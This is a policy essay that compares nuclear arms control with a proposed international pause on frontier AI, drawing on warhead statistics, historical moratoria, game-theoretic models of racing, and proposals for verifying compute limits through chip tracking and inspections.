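The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%, according to estimates in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated). Nine states own the warheads. Russia has 5,420 and the United States 5,042, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. China has 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

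Kristensen and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of the fall in warhead numbers happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had collapsed, although officials often credit arms control. Some of the biggest steps involved no treaty. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises. Neither side could properly verify the other's. Treaties helped make cuts predictable and harder to reverse, but they were much less effective at producing cuts while the rivalry was intense. The world total of warheads kept rising for 14 years after SALT.

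The treaties also covered only part of each arsenal. New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads is less than a third of what either country has today, because it excluded warheads that are in storage, have short ranges or await dismantlement. The treaty also did not stop either side from replacing old missiles with better ones. All nine nuclear states are modernising their forces, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The world total still falls slightly each year because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for use has started to rise, by roughly 130 in the past year.

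### Is there a precedent for a pause?

No government held back from building the first bomb for fear of what it would do. Britain paused its wartime project, but only because it needed the resources elsewhere, and it sent its experts to join the Americans.

The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to an AI pause, because it was the more powerful successor to a weapon that already existed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such a weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a cheater would eventually have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the explosion.

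Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. He was probably right, though the United States never offered to hold back.

There have been several real pauses, though in narrower activities:

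- **Testing, 1958–61.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, and within two months it had set off the largest explosion in history. It had evidently been preparing during the pause.
- **Testing since the 1990s.** The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and only North Korea is known to have done so since 1998. A 1996 treaty banning all tests never entered into force.
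- **Missile defence.** The ABM Treaty banned the superpowers from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space, as well as from deploying them. It lasted 30 years.
- **Battleships.** The naval powers that met in Washington in 1922 agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and later extended this "holiday" to 1936. They competed in cruisers instead.

These cases show that rivals can halt a military technology for years and even ban development, as the ABM Treaty did. But the parties thought they could do without what they gave up. By the time testing stopped in the 1990s, the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could use computers to check that its weapons still worked. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and battleships were straining national budgets.

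An AI pause would be harder to achieve than past nuclear restraint, because many of the people who would have to agree to it expect the next models to be much more valuable than the current ones. Truman's advisers expected the same of the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi's idea also relied on outsiders being able to detect a bomb test, whereas a company can train and test an AI model inside an ordinary data centre.

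The testing halt is under strain. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty in 2023. American officials have accused China of resuming tests, and the two governments discussed the accusation quietly in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. A statement described in APLN's *When Diplomacy Still Works* urges American allies not to support a US return to explosive testing.

### Do only equals make agreements?

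Arms control is often thought to require parity, or rough equality in the capability that an agreement would limit. On this view, the stronger side will not give up its lead and the weaker side will not agree to stay behind. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the changes that might have allowed a deal in the 1940s, and Daley notes that some strategic agreements rest partly on it. If they are right, the United States and China will have to wait until neither is clearly ahead in AI before they can agree to limit it.

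The record includes several agreements between unequal parties.

| Agreement | Balance at the time | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States ahead | 525,000 tons of battleships each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union | The same ban for everyone |
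| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had tested a bomb | The five keep their weapons and the others forgo them |
| SALT launcher freeze, 1972 | Roughly equal overall | About 2,350 Soviet missile launchers and 1,710 American ones |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union had more missiles of this kind | 1,846 Soviet missiles destroyed and 846 American ones, leaving none on either side |
| New START, 2010 | Roughly equal | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each |

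Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. SALT's unequal ceilings offset an American lead in bombers and multiple-warhead missiles, so the package as a whole was fairly even. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both sides ended with none of the missiles it banned, and their overall arsenals were roughly equal.

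The Washington treaty is stronger evidence. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage partly because the United States could have outbuilt it by a much wider margin in an open race. Japan also won a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made its smaller fleet safer in its own waters. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew the lowest ratio its negotiators would accept. The unequal limit on the main weapon of the day lasted about 14 years, though many Japanese naval officers resented it and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

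The Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, when it was far behind the United States. The ban did not prevent it from catching up, because it could still build missiles and test warheads underground. The Cuban missile crisis, only nine months earlier, had also shown both leaders how close they were to a war that neither could win. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries.

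Unequal states therefore seem able to make strategic agreements, although the evidence suggests that the superpowers capped their own long-range nuclear forces only when they were roughly equal. A weaker state has signed other limits when it could not win the race anyway, when it received something in return, or when the agreement left it room to catch up. China might accept some limits on AI for the same reasons while it is behind, though probably not a ceiling that locked in an American lead.

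Nuclear diplomacy with China is now a test of the parity claim. China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, as Reuters explained in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile, by SIPRI's estimate. But on the day of the summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would still leave the Americans with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times China's total. If Trump described the offer accurately, Beijing is asking for a smaller gap and does not insist on equality. Xi's published remarks also left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

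It is unclear what parity would mean among three rivals. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, in case it has to fight both, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined. If A, R and C are the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, the first demand requires A ≥ R + C and the second requires R ≥ A + C. Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 2C, so both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three such powers. AI may be simpler in this respect, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

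### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have them. Supporters of an AI treaty often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this, while sceptics attribute it to other causes.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the original five, and that most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them. Where American support was in doubt, as in Israel's case, allies built the bomb. The article adds that most South Koreans now want nuclear weapons because they doubt that support too.

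Two cases from the 1970s support this view. South Korea and Taiwan started secret weapons programmes after signing or joining the treaty, and backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection or nuclear supplies. But an American guarantee was not always enough, because Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO. Some countries also gave up weapons without a guarantee. Sweden ended a serious weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined the treaty in 1991.

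The Free Beacon's count also makes the treaty look worse than it was. Of the four newer nuclear states, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003. Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed. This does not prove that the treaty worked, since countries that wanted a bomb had a reason to stay out, and Iraq joined and cheated. The treaty probably helped most by reassuring countries that would hold back if their neighbours did. It gave them a common promise not to build nuclear weapons and inspectors to check it. American pressure and the treaty also reinforced each other, because it was easier to punish a country for breaking its word than for pursuing a weapon it had never renounced.

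Scarce materials are a third explanation. In the 1940s the United States tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, but the Soviet Union found enough in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Turning uranium into bomb material proved harder than finding it. Pakistan began its programme in 1972 and obtained stolen designs for enrichment machines, but did not test a bomb until 1998. Controls on materials have delayed weapons programmes, often by decades, but they have not stopped a government that was determined and willing to pay.

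McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped turn moral disapproval of nuclear weapons into an international norm, and that something similar could discourage dangerous AI practices. The taboo against nuclear weapons explains why nobody has used one since 1945 better than it explains why so few states own them. It may have indirectly limited their spread, since governments have less reason to acquire a weapon they can hardly imagine using. But the taboo grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable disaster.

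American protection is the most convincing explanation for why the richest and most capable countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, did not build them. Such an arrangement would be hard to reproduce for AI. A country can do without its own bomb if an ally promises to retaliate on its behalf, but it would also want AI for its hospitals, offices and factories. To keep it from building frontier models, the leading states would probably have to share most of those benefits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for with nuclear power.

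That treaty is weaker than it was. Its members review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations, the last attempt at consensus failed over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. The drafters had already removed a call for a successor to New START and criticism of the nuclear states for expanding their arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the war in Iran and to the five recognised nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The treaty's obligations still remain in force, and North Korea is the only country to have left.

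## Does AI's usefulness make a pause impossible?

The powers that stopped building battleships and gave up most missile defences thought they could do without them. Few governments think that about AI. Many people conclude that no government will agree to stop improving it, or keep its promise if it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. More capable AI would give whoever builds it large economic and military gains.
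2. States and companies do not forgo gains of that size.
3. Therefore they will not agree to a pause, or the pause will not hold.

### The case that nobody can stop AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to join. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

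Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

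These cases show that one inventor can rarely prevent a technology by refusing to work on it. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had cheap aluminium anyway. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so we can't learn from their story what would have happened if both their governments had tried to.

Barnett has also compared pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human workers would make economies grow ten times as fast or more. AI would then produce most new technology and most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be close to stopping technology itself. Barnett adds that faster progress could save billions of lives through better medicine. These are mainly arguments that a pause would be a mistake. They would rule out a pause only if governments came to agree with Barnett about the losses and thought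 they outweighed the dangers.

### What a pause would cost

A pause on AI in 2026 would stop companies from building more capable models, but people could keep using the ones they have. A pause on electricity in 1880 would have kept it out of homes and factories altogether, because almost nobody had electric light or power yet and Thomas Edison's first power station in New York was still two years away. Pausing AI now would be more like banning better generators after most cities had electricity. That would still have been costly, but factories would have kept getting more out of the generators they could already buy.

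The cost of a pause depends heavily on its length. If new models would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a ten-year pause would leave the economy less than half the size it would otherwise have reached. A one-year pause would leave it only about 7% smaller at every later date (1.02 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.93). These figures probably overstate the loss, because they assume that existing models would add nothing to growth during the pause. If both rivals paused, each would be poorer than it could have been, but neither would fall behind the other.

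Some people expect existing models to keep growth going during a pause, but Barnett replies that most pause proposals would limit the supply of chips. Companies need chips to train robots as well as language models, and to run the simulations in which robots practise. A pause enforced this way would slow some uses of AI that the pause's supporters want to keep. This is a good reason to limit the largest training runs instead of the general supply of chips, though such a limit would be harder to enforce.

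Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that governments can forgo it entirely. If they are right, a permanent ban on more capable AI will fail, but a pause of several years might not, because a pause is only a delay. Supporters of a pause mostly want time to learn how to control such systems, and a delay would give them that even if the systems were eventually built.

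### Valuable technologies that people have held back

Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

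In all three cases the authorities tried to keep a technique from people who wanted it and could copy it cheaply. Any government that tries to keep a finished AI model from spreading will probably fail too. A pause is different, because the few states able to build a technology would agree not to build it. Even secrecy can work for a long time. China kept silk production almost entirely to itself for centuries after it began selling silk to the West, although news and people travelled much more slowly then.

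People have also held back technologies that would have been very valuable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many examples. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and then agreed on guidelines for the research. Hardly any country tries to improve its population through genetic engineering, although no worldwide treaty forbids it. China imprisoned one of its scientists for editing the genes of babies.

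In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, studies three cases in more detail. The largest is geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Safety rules made nuclear power plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, but they did not do so until several vaccines already had approval.

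AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms and to the incentives of regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. It also identifies the main weakness of its evidence, which is that much of the value would have gone to the public. A drug company that finished its vaccine a month early would have saved many lives without necessarily selling many more doses. But much of AI's value goes to the company that sells the model and the state that controls it. The three cases show that people don't build everything worth building, but not that anyone would give up a large advantage over a competitor.

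Human cloning is the one case that Barnett and colleagues call a "genuine counterexample". They play it down because a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the children to grow up before it saw any benefit. A better AI model can bring benefits within months. This difference makes cloning a poor guide to how states will behave over AI. But people have refrained from cloning humans for about a generation, and many supporters of an AI pause would be very happy with a pause of that length.

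Biological weapons are a closer parallel, because they were military and both superpowers had them. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

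The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is fair evidence that states might cheat on an AI pause. But the United States suspected this cheating by the 1980s and did not restart its own programme. It could hold back because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and because biological weapons act slowly and are hard to aim. A state that discovered its rival had secretly built a far more capable AI might have much more to fear.

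### Two replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which wants to build AI that helps individuals compete, so he too has a commercial interest. His title compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago argues that societies at a similar level of development have made different choices. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not build carts. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon long before there was any commercial reason to go.

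Most of Drago's examples show people speeding up a technology. Getting every rival to forgo a valuable technology is harder than funding an additional one. But his examples still matter for a pause, because rivals give up less by holding back if they have a good substitute. He suggests building systems that are superhuman in one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and using them in place of general systems that can do every job. If such tools could deliver most of the medical benefits Barnett hopes for, a pause on general systems would sacrifice much less.

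Drago also complains that nothing could prove the Mechanize view wrong. If a society lacks some technology, a determinist can always say that it wasn't very important or that its time has not yet come. Determinists could meet this objection by making a more specific prediction, such as that no state able to build a technology that brings a large advantage within five years will go without it for more than ten years. That prediction could be proved false, but the cases above hardly test it. The benefits of cloning come too slowly, those of geoengineering are spread across the world, and biological weapons add little to a nuclear arsenal.

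Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. People can build institutions and tools that help them make decisions together, and Kulveit sees a race between those doing so and those automating away the value of human work. The determinists' best answer is that such institutions may need a century to mature, while AI may need only a decade. But a pause would require something less ambitious, because so few states can build frontier models that an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers.

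The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Mechanize's. States seldom give up a quick and large advantage while their rivals remain free to take it. A simple game helps to answer the separate question of whether they would give it up together.

### A game between two states

Suppose two equal states must each decide whether to develop more capable AI or hold back. Four numbers, in arbitrary units, describe what is at stake:

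- *b* = 10 is the benefit a state gets from developing, beyond what existing models already provide.
- *s* = 20 is the extra benefit of being the only one to develop.
- *l* = 60 is the loss to a state that holds back while its rival develops.
- *r* is the expected loss from catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, that each developer imposes on both states. It equals the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage.

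If both states hold back, each gets 0. If only one develops, it gets b + s − r, while the other gets −l − r. If both develop, each gets b − 2r, because there are two sources of danger.

If a state's rival is holding back, the state gets 30 − r by developing and 0 by holding back, so it should hold back if r is more than 30. If the rival is developing, the state gets 10 − 2r by developing and −60 − r by holding back, so it should hold back only if r is more than 70. The table shows three cases.

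| r | Both hold back | Only one develops | Both develop | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 each | 10 for the developer, −80 for the other | −30 each | Develop, whatever the rival does |
| 50 | 0 each | −20 for the developer, −110 for the other | −90 each | Do the same as the rival |
| 80 | 0 each | −50 for the developer, −140 for the other | −150 each | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

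At r = 20 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by developing whatever the other does, yet both end up with −30 when they could have had 0. People who say that AI's usefulness makes a pause impossible usually have this case in mind. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each state gains by breaking it. (If r were below 5, both states would be better off developing than holding back, and there would be nothing to agree about.)

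At r = 50 the states face what game theorists call an assurance problem. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change course, and the same is true if both develop. Each state wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so, and it needs less trust as the danger grows. Holding back is the better choice if a state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (70 − r) ÷ 40, which is 75% at r = 40, 50% at r = 50 and 25% at r = 60.

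At r = 80, neither state needs a treaty to hold back, because developing AI would hurt it more than falling behind would. Grace compares such cases to the way the whole world manages not to eat sand. Nobody has to enforce this, because people know that eating sand is bad for them.

Much of the academic dispute is over which row of the table is closest to reality. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the assurance problem. They point out that people who want to race usually assume superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, the race is also more dangerous, since a state about to lose might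 go to war to prevent it.

### How much usefulness matters

Raising the economic value of AI raises both thresholds by the same amount. If b rises from 10 to 40, a state should hold back only if r exceeds 60 when its rival holds back, or 100 when its rival develops. At r = 50 the states are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 80 each should hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. The argument from usefulness is partly correct, because AI becomes harder to restrain as it becomes more valuable. But however large b is, some level of danger would outweigh it, so usefulness alone can't make a pause impossible.

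Nuclear weapons have almost no civilian value. With b at zero and the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds fall to 20 and 60, so states should restrain themselves at lower levels of risk. The superpowers still built the hydrogen bomb because l was large, and each feared falling behind more than it feared the weapon. They limited their missiles only after second-strike capability had made s and l small. AI has a much higher b, and nothing comparable has yet reduced its s and l.

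A treaty can change the payoffs by punishing states that cheat. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. At r = 20, a state whose rival is complying gains 10 by cheating, so it does better to comply if the expected penalty is above 10. A 50% chance of detection and sanctions worth 25 would be enough, because the expected penalty would be 12.5. If b were 40, the expected penalty would have to be more than 40.

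A penalty of this size only turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. If one state cheats anyway, it would take an expected penalty of more than 50 to keep the other from following. Sanctions that severe would be hard to impose on the United States or China, because they would also damage the economies of the countries imposing them.

Sharing the benefits can work as well as punishment. If the states agreed in advance that whoever built the technology would share it, s might fall to 5 and l to 15, which would lower the thresholds to 15 and 25. At r = 20, each state would then do better to keep a promise to hold back, as long as its rival kept it too. The state that expects to win has the least reason to offer this, unless it also fears the catastrophe.

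The United States and China are not equals in AI, and a lead changes the incentives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a contest for superintelligence in which one state may be ahead. A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no such risk. Their formulas can be worked out for a contest in which the winner takes everything and the better-placed state usually wins:

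- If the two are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races.
- If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both go at the same speed, it should pause whatever its rival does once the figure passes about 1.4. The state behind should keep racing until the figure reaches about 3.6, even if the leader pauses.

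A state that is behind has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety while the leader is careful. On these assumptions, China would be harder to persuade to pause than the United States. But the model makes a pause look more attractive by assuming that a pausing state eventually builds superintelligence with no risk. If a pause only reduced the danger, states would have less reason to accept one.

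### If one developer is enough to ruin everyone

The game above assumes that two developers are twice as dangerous as one. At the opposite extreme, more capable AI is either safe or ruinous, and nobody knows which. If it is ruinous, one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, so a second adds no danger.

The threshold of 70 then disappears. A state whose rival is developing faces the same danger whether or not it develops too. It gets 10 − r by developing and −60 − r by holding back, so developing is better by 70 however large r is. The threshold of 30 remains, because a state whose rival holds back can still prevent the catastrophe by holding back too.

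Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares AI developers to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one neighbour's candles will burn it down, so the other may as well light candles too. Conitzer finds it odd that they would end up in this situation, since both could leave the candles unlit. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and they carried on when only large ones were available. AI developers may likewise be racing to build systems that can improve themselves because they raced to build less dangerous ones before.

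Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same reasoning to make the strongest formal case for the determinists. In Tan's model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike. The risk of catastrophe therefore cancels out of each competitor's decision, so even a huge danger does not slow anyone down. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which competitors release a system they expect to do more harm than good. This region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because the added harm worsens the expected result without changing competitors' decisions.

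By 2026 companies in both countries were already racing, so Tan's starting point is realistic. But his conclusion depends on the danger being the same whether or not a state races. It probably isn't, because a state under pressure from a close rival has less time to test its systems, and two developers have more chances to make a fatal mistake than one. A state can also do safety research that its rival can use. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed and an uncontrolled system has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The state's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer.

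Tan also contrasts his result with a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), which looks at states that have not yet begun to race. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, because a larger danger may not stop either state if each assumes the other will continue, but it can stop both if they are able to stop at the same time. This makes a negotiated pause much more promising than one that a single state begins in the hope that others will follow.

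### States act on the danger they perceive

Nobody can measure r, so governments have to act on their own estimates. Experts disagree so widely that a government could find respectable support for almost any position. Roussel and colleagues took their figure of 15% from surveys of AI researchers. The median researcher puts the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad.

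Disagreement between states can be as harmful as a low estimate, because one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose one state believes that r is 20 and the other believes that it is 50. The first will develop AI whatever the second does. The second would hold back if it trusted the first to do the same, but it can see that the first will develop. By its own estimate, it gets −90 by joining in and −110 by holding back, so it joins a race it would have preferred to avoid.

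The worried state therefore has good reason to try to change the sceptic's mind. If it could raise the sceptic's estimate from 20 to 40, both states would be willing to hold back, provided they trusted each other. But the sceptic may suspect a trick, because a state that wanted to catch up would exaggerate the danger. Joint experiments, or tests that each side can repeat on its own models, would be more convincing than warnings from a rival.

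Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are shifting in favour of restraint. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and to President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. This trend is less steady than they suggest, since Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Polls of Americans are also weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

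More recent evidence comes mostly from inside the industry. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. All four have a great deal to gain from AI, so their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody who could profit from it would hold back. But each wants the others to slow down too, and none stopped alone. People behave this way in an assurance problem, where each would slow down if the others did. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma, who would do better to keep going whatever the others did, would also call for everyone to slow down.

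A serious accident might change minds faster than argument would. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite disasters such as Fukushima. But Tan expects accidents short of total ruin to have little effect on the AI race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before. An accident would probably matter most if the two governments already had a way to stop together. Otherwise, each might become more frightened but still expect the other to continue.

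Real states also choose repeatedly and can respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, they may either race or slow down together, and when it is high, only slowing down can last. This is close to the pattern in the two-state game, even though these companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

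In their model, each company can hold back partly because it will see if the other speeds up. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, as AI developers do when they use a model internally before releasing it. The longer a company can hide that it has sped up, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

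## Checking compliance: uranium, chips and what inspectors would need to see

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody is likely to notice it. Nuclear inspectors detect cheating mainly by tracking nuclear material. Nobody can build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the states that make them can refuse to share them. An essential ingredient that its holders can withhold is called an excludable input. If AI has one, governments could use it to stop powerful models from spreading. Even if AI doesn't, governments might be able to check a promise not to train such models, because people can often count things they cannot withhold.

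### Uranium and chips

The advanced AI chip is the best candidate for something inspectors could track as they track uranium, but chips are far less scarce than bomb material. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs uranium enriched to around 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. Nobody sells highly enriched uranium on the open market, whereas companies sell AI chips by the million. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

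Enriched uranium is also easier to detect in small amounts. An inspector can wipe a cloth over a wall and find particles long after enrichment has stopped. Chips leave no such trace, and servers containing a few hundred of them look like any others. But 100,000 chips draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

Chips compare most favorably with uranium in how concentrated their supply is. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Only a few companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

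Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but an AI developer who lacks the best chips can use more of an older kind or find a training method that needs less computing. An even bigger difference is that a finished AI model is easy to copy. A second bomb takes as much material as the first, while a model is a file, about one terabyte for the leading open models, and can run on a few chips. American and Soviet inspectors could watch the other side destroy missiles, but nobody knows how to prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model, so controls on chips have to work before training ends.

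### The case that AI has no uranium

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no excludable input. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials to some countries for energy and deny them to others. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have less need to collect chips. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can delay a country's competitors but cannot exclude them permanently.

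This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI from a determined great power, but a weaker one against a limit that both powers accept. In 1922 Britain and the United States could not have kept Japan from building battleships, but they could count the ones it built. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI writers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme is not supplying a weapons programme. Arms control verification lets rivals check that each is keeping an agreed limit, and can do so without denying anyone the technology. Horowitz and Kahn's last point also concerns existing models, but training a more capable one still takes a very large cluster of chips.

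### Counting and watching chips

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the best place to control AI, because it is detectable and measurable, its suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make it. Hatz includes their paper among proposals that treat chips much as nuclear controls treat fissile material.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what inspectors might do. It considers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared job was what its operator said it was, and rule out undeclared jobs in both known and hidden data centres.

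Suppose a company declares one training run at a data centre. Inspectors could pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it on a small cluster that both governments trust, and check that the results match. If the cluster is secure, they would not need to see the model. They could then use power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site did. If the declared run accounts for 60 days of full use but the readings imply 100, the company would have to explain the other 40 days' worth of computing.

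Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies.

The three technical methods could be the most precise, but states will probably be able to get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Governments could start using the other three with little preparation. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

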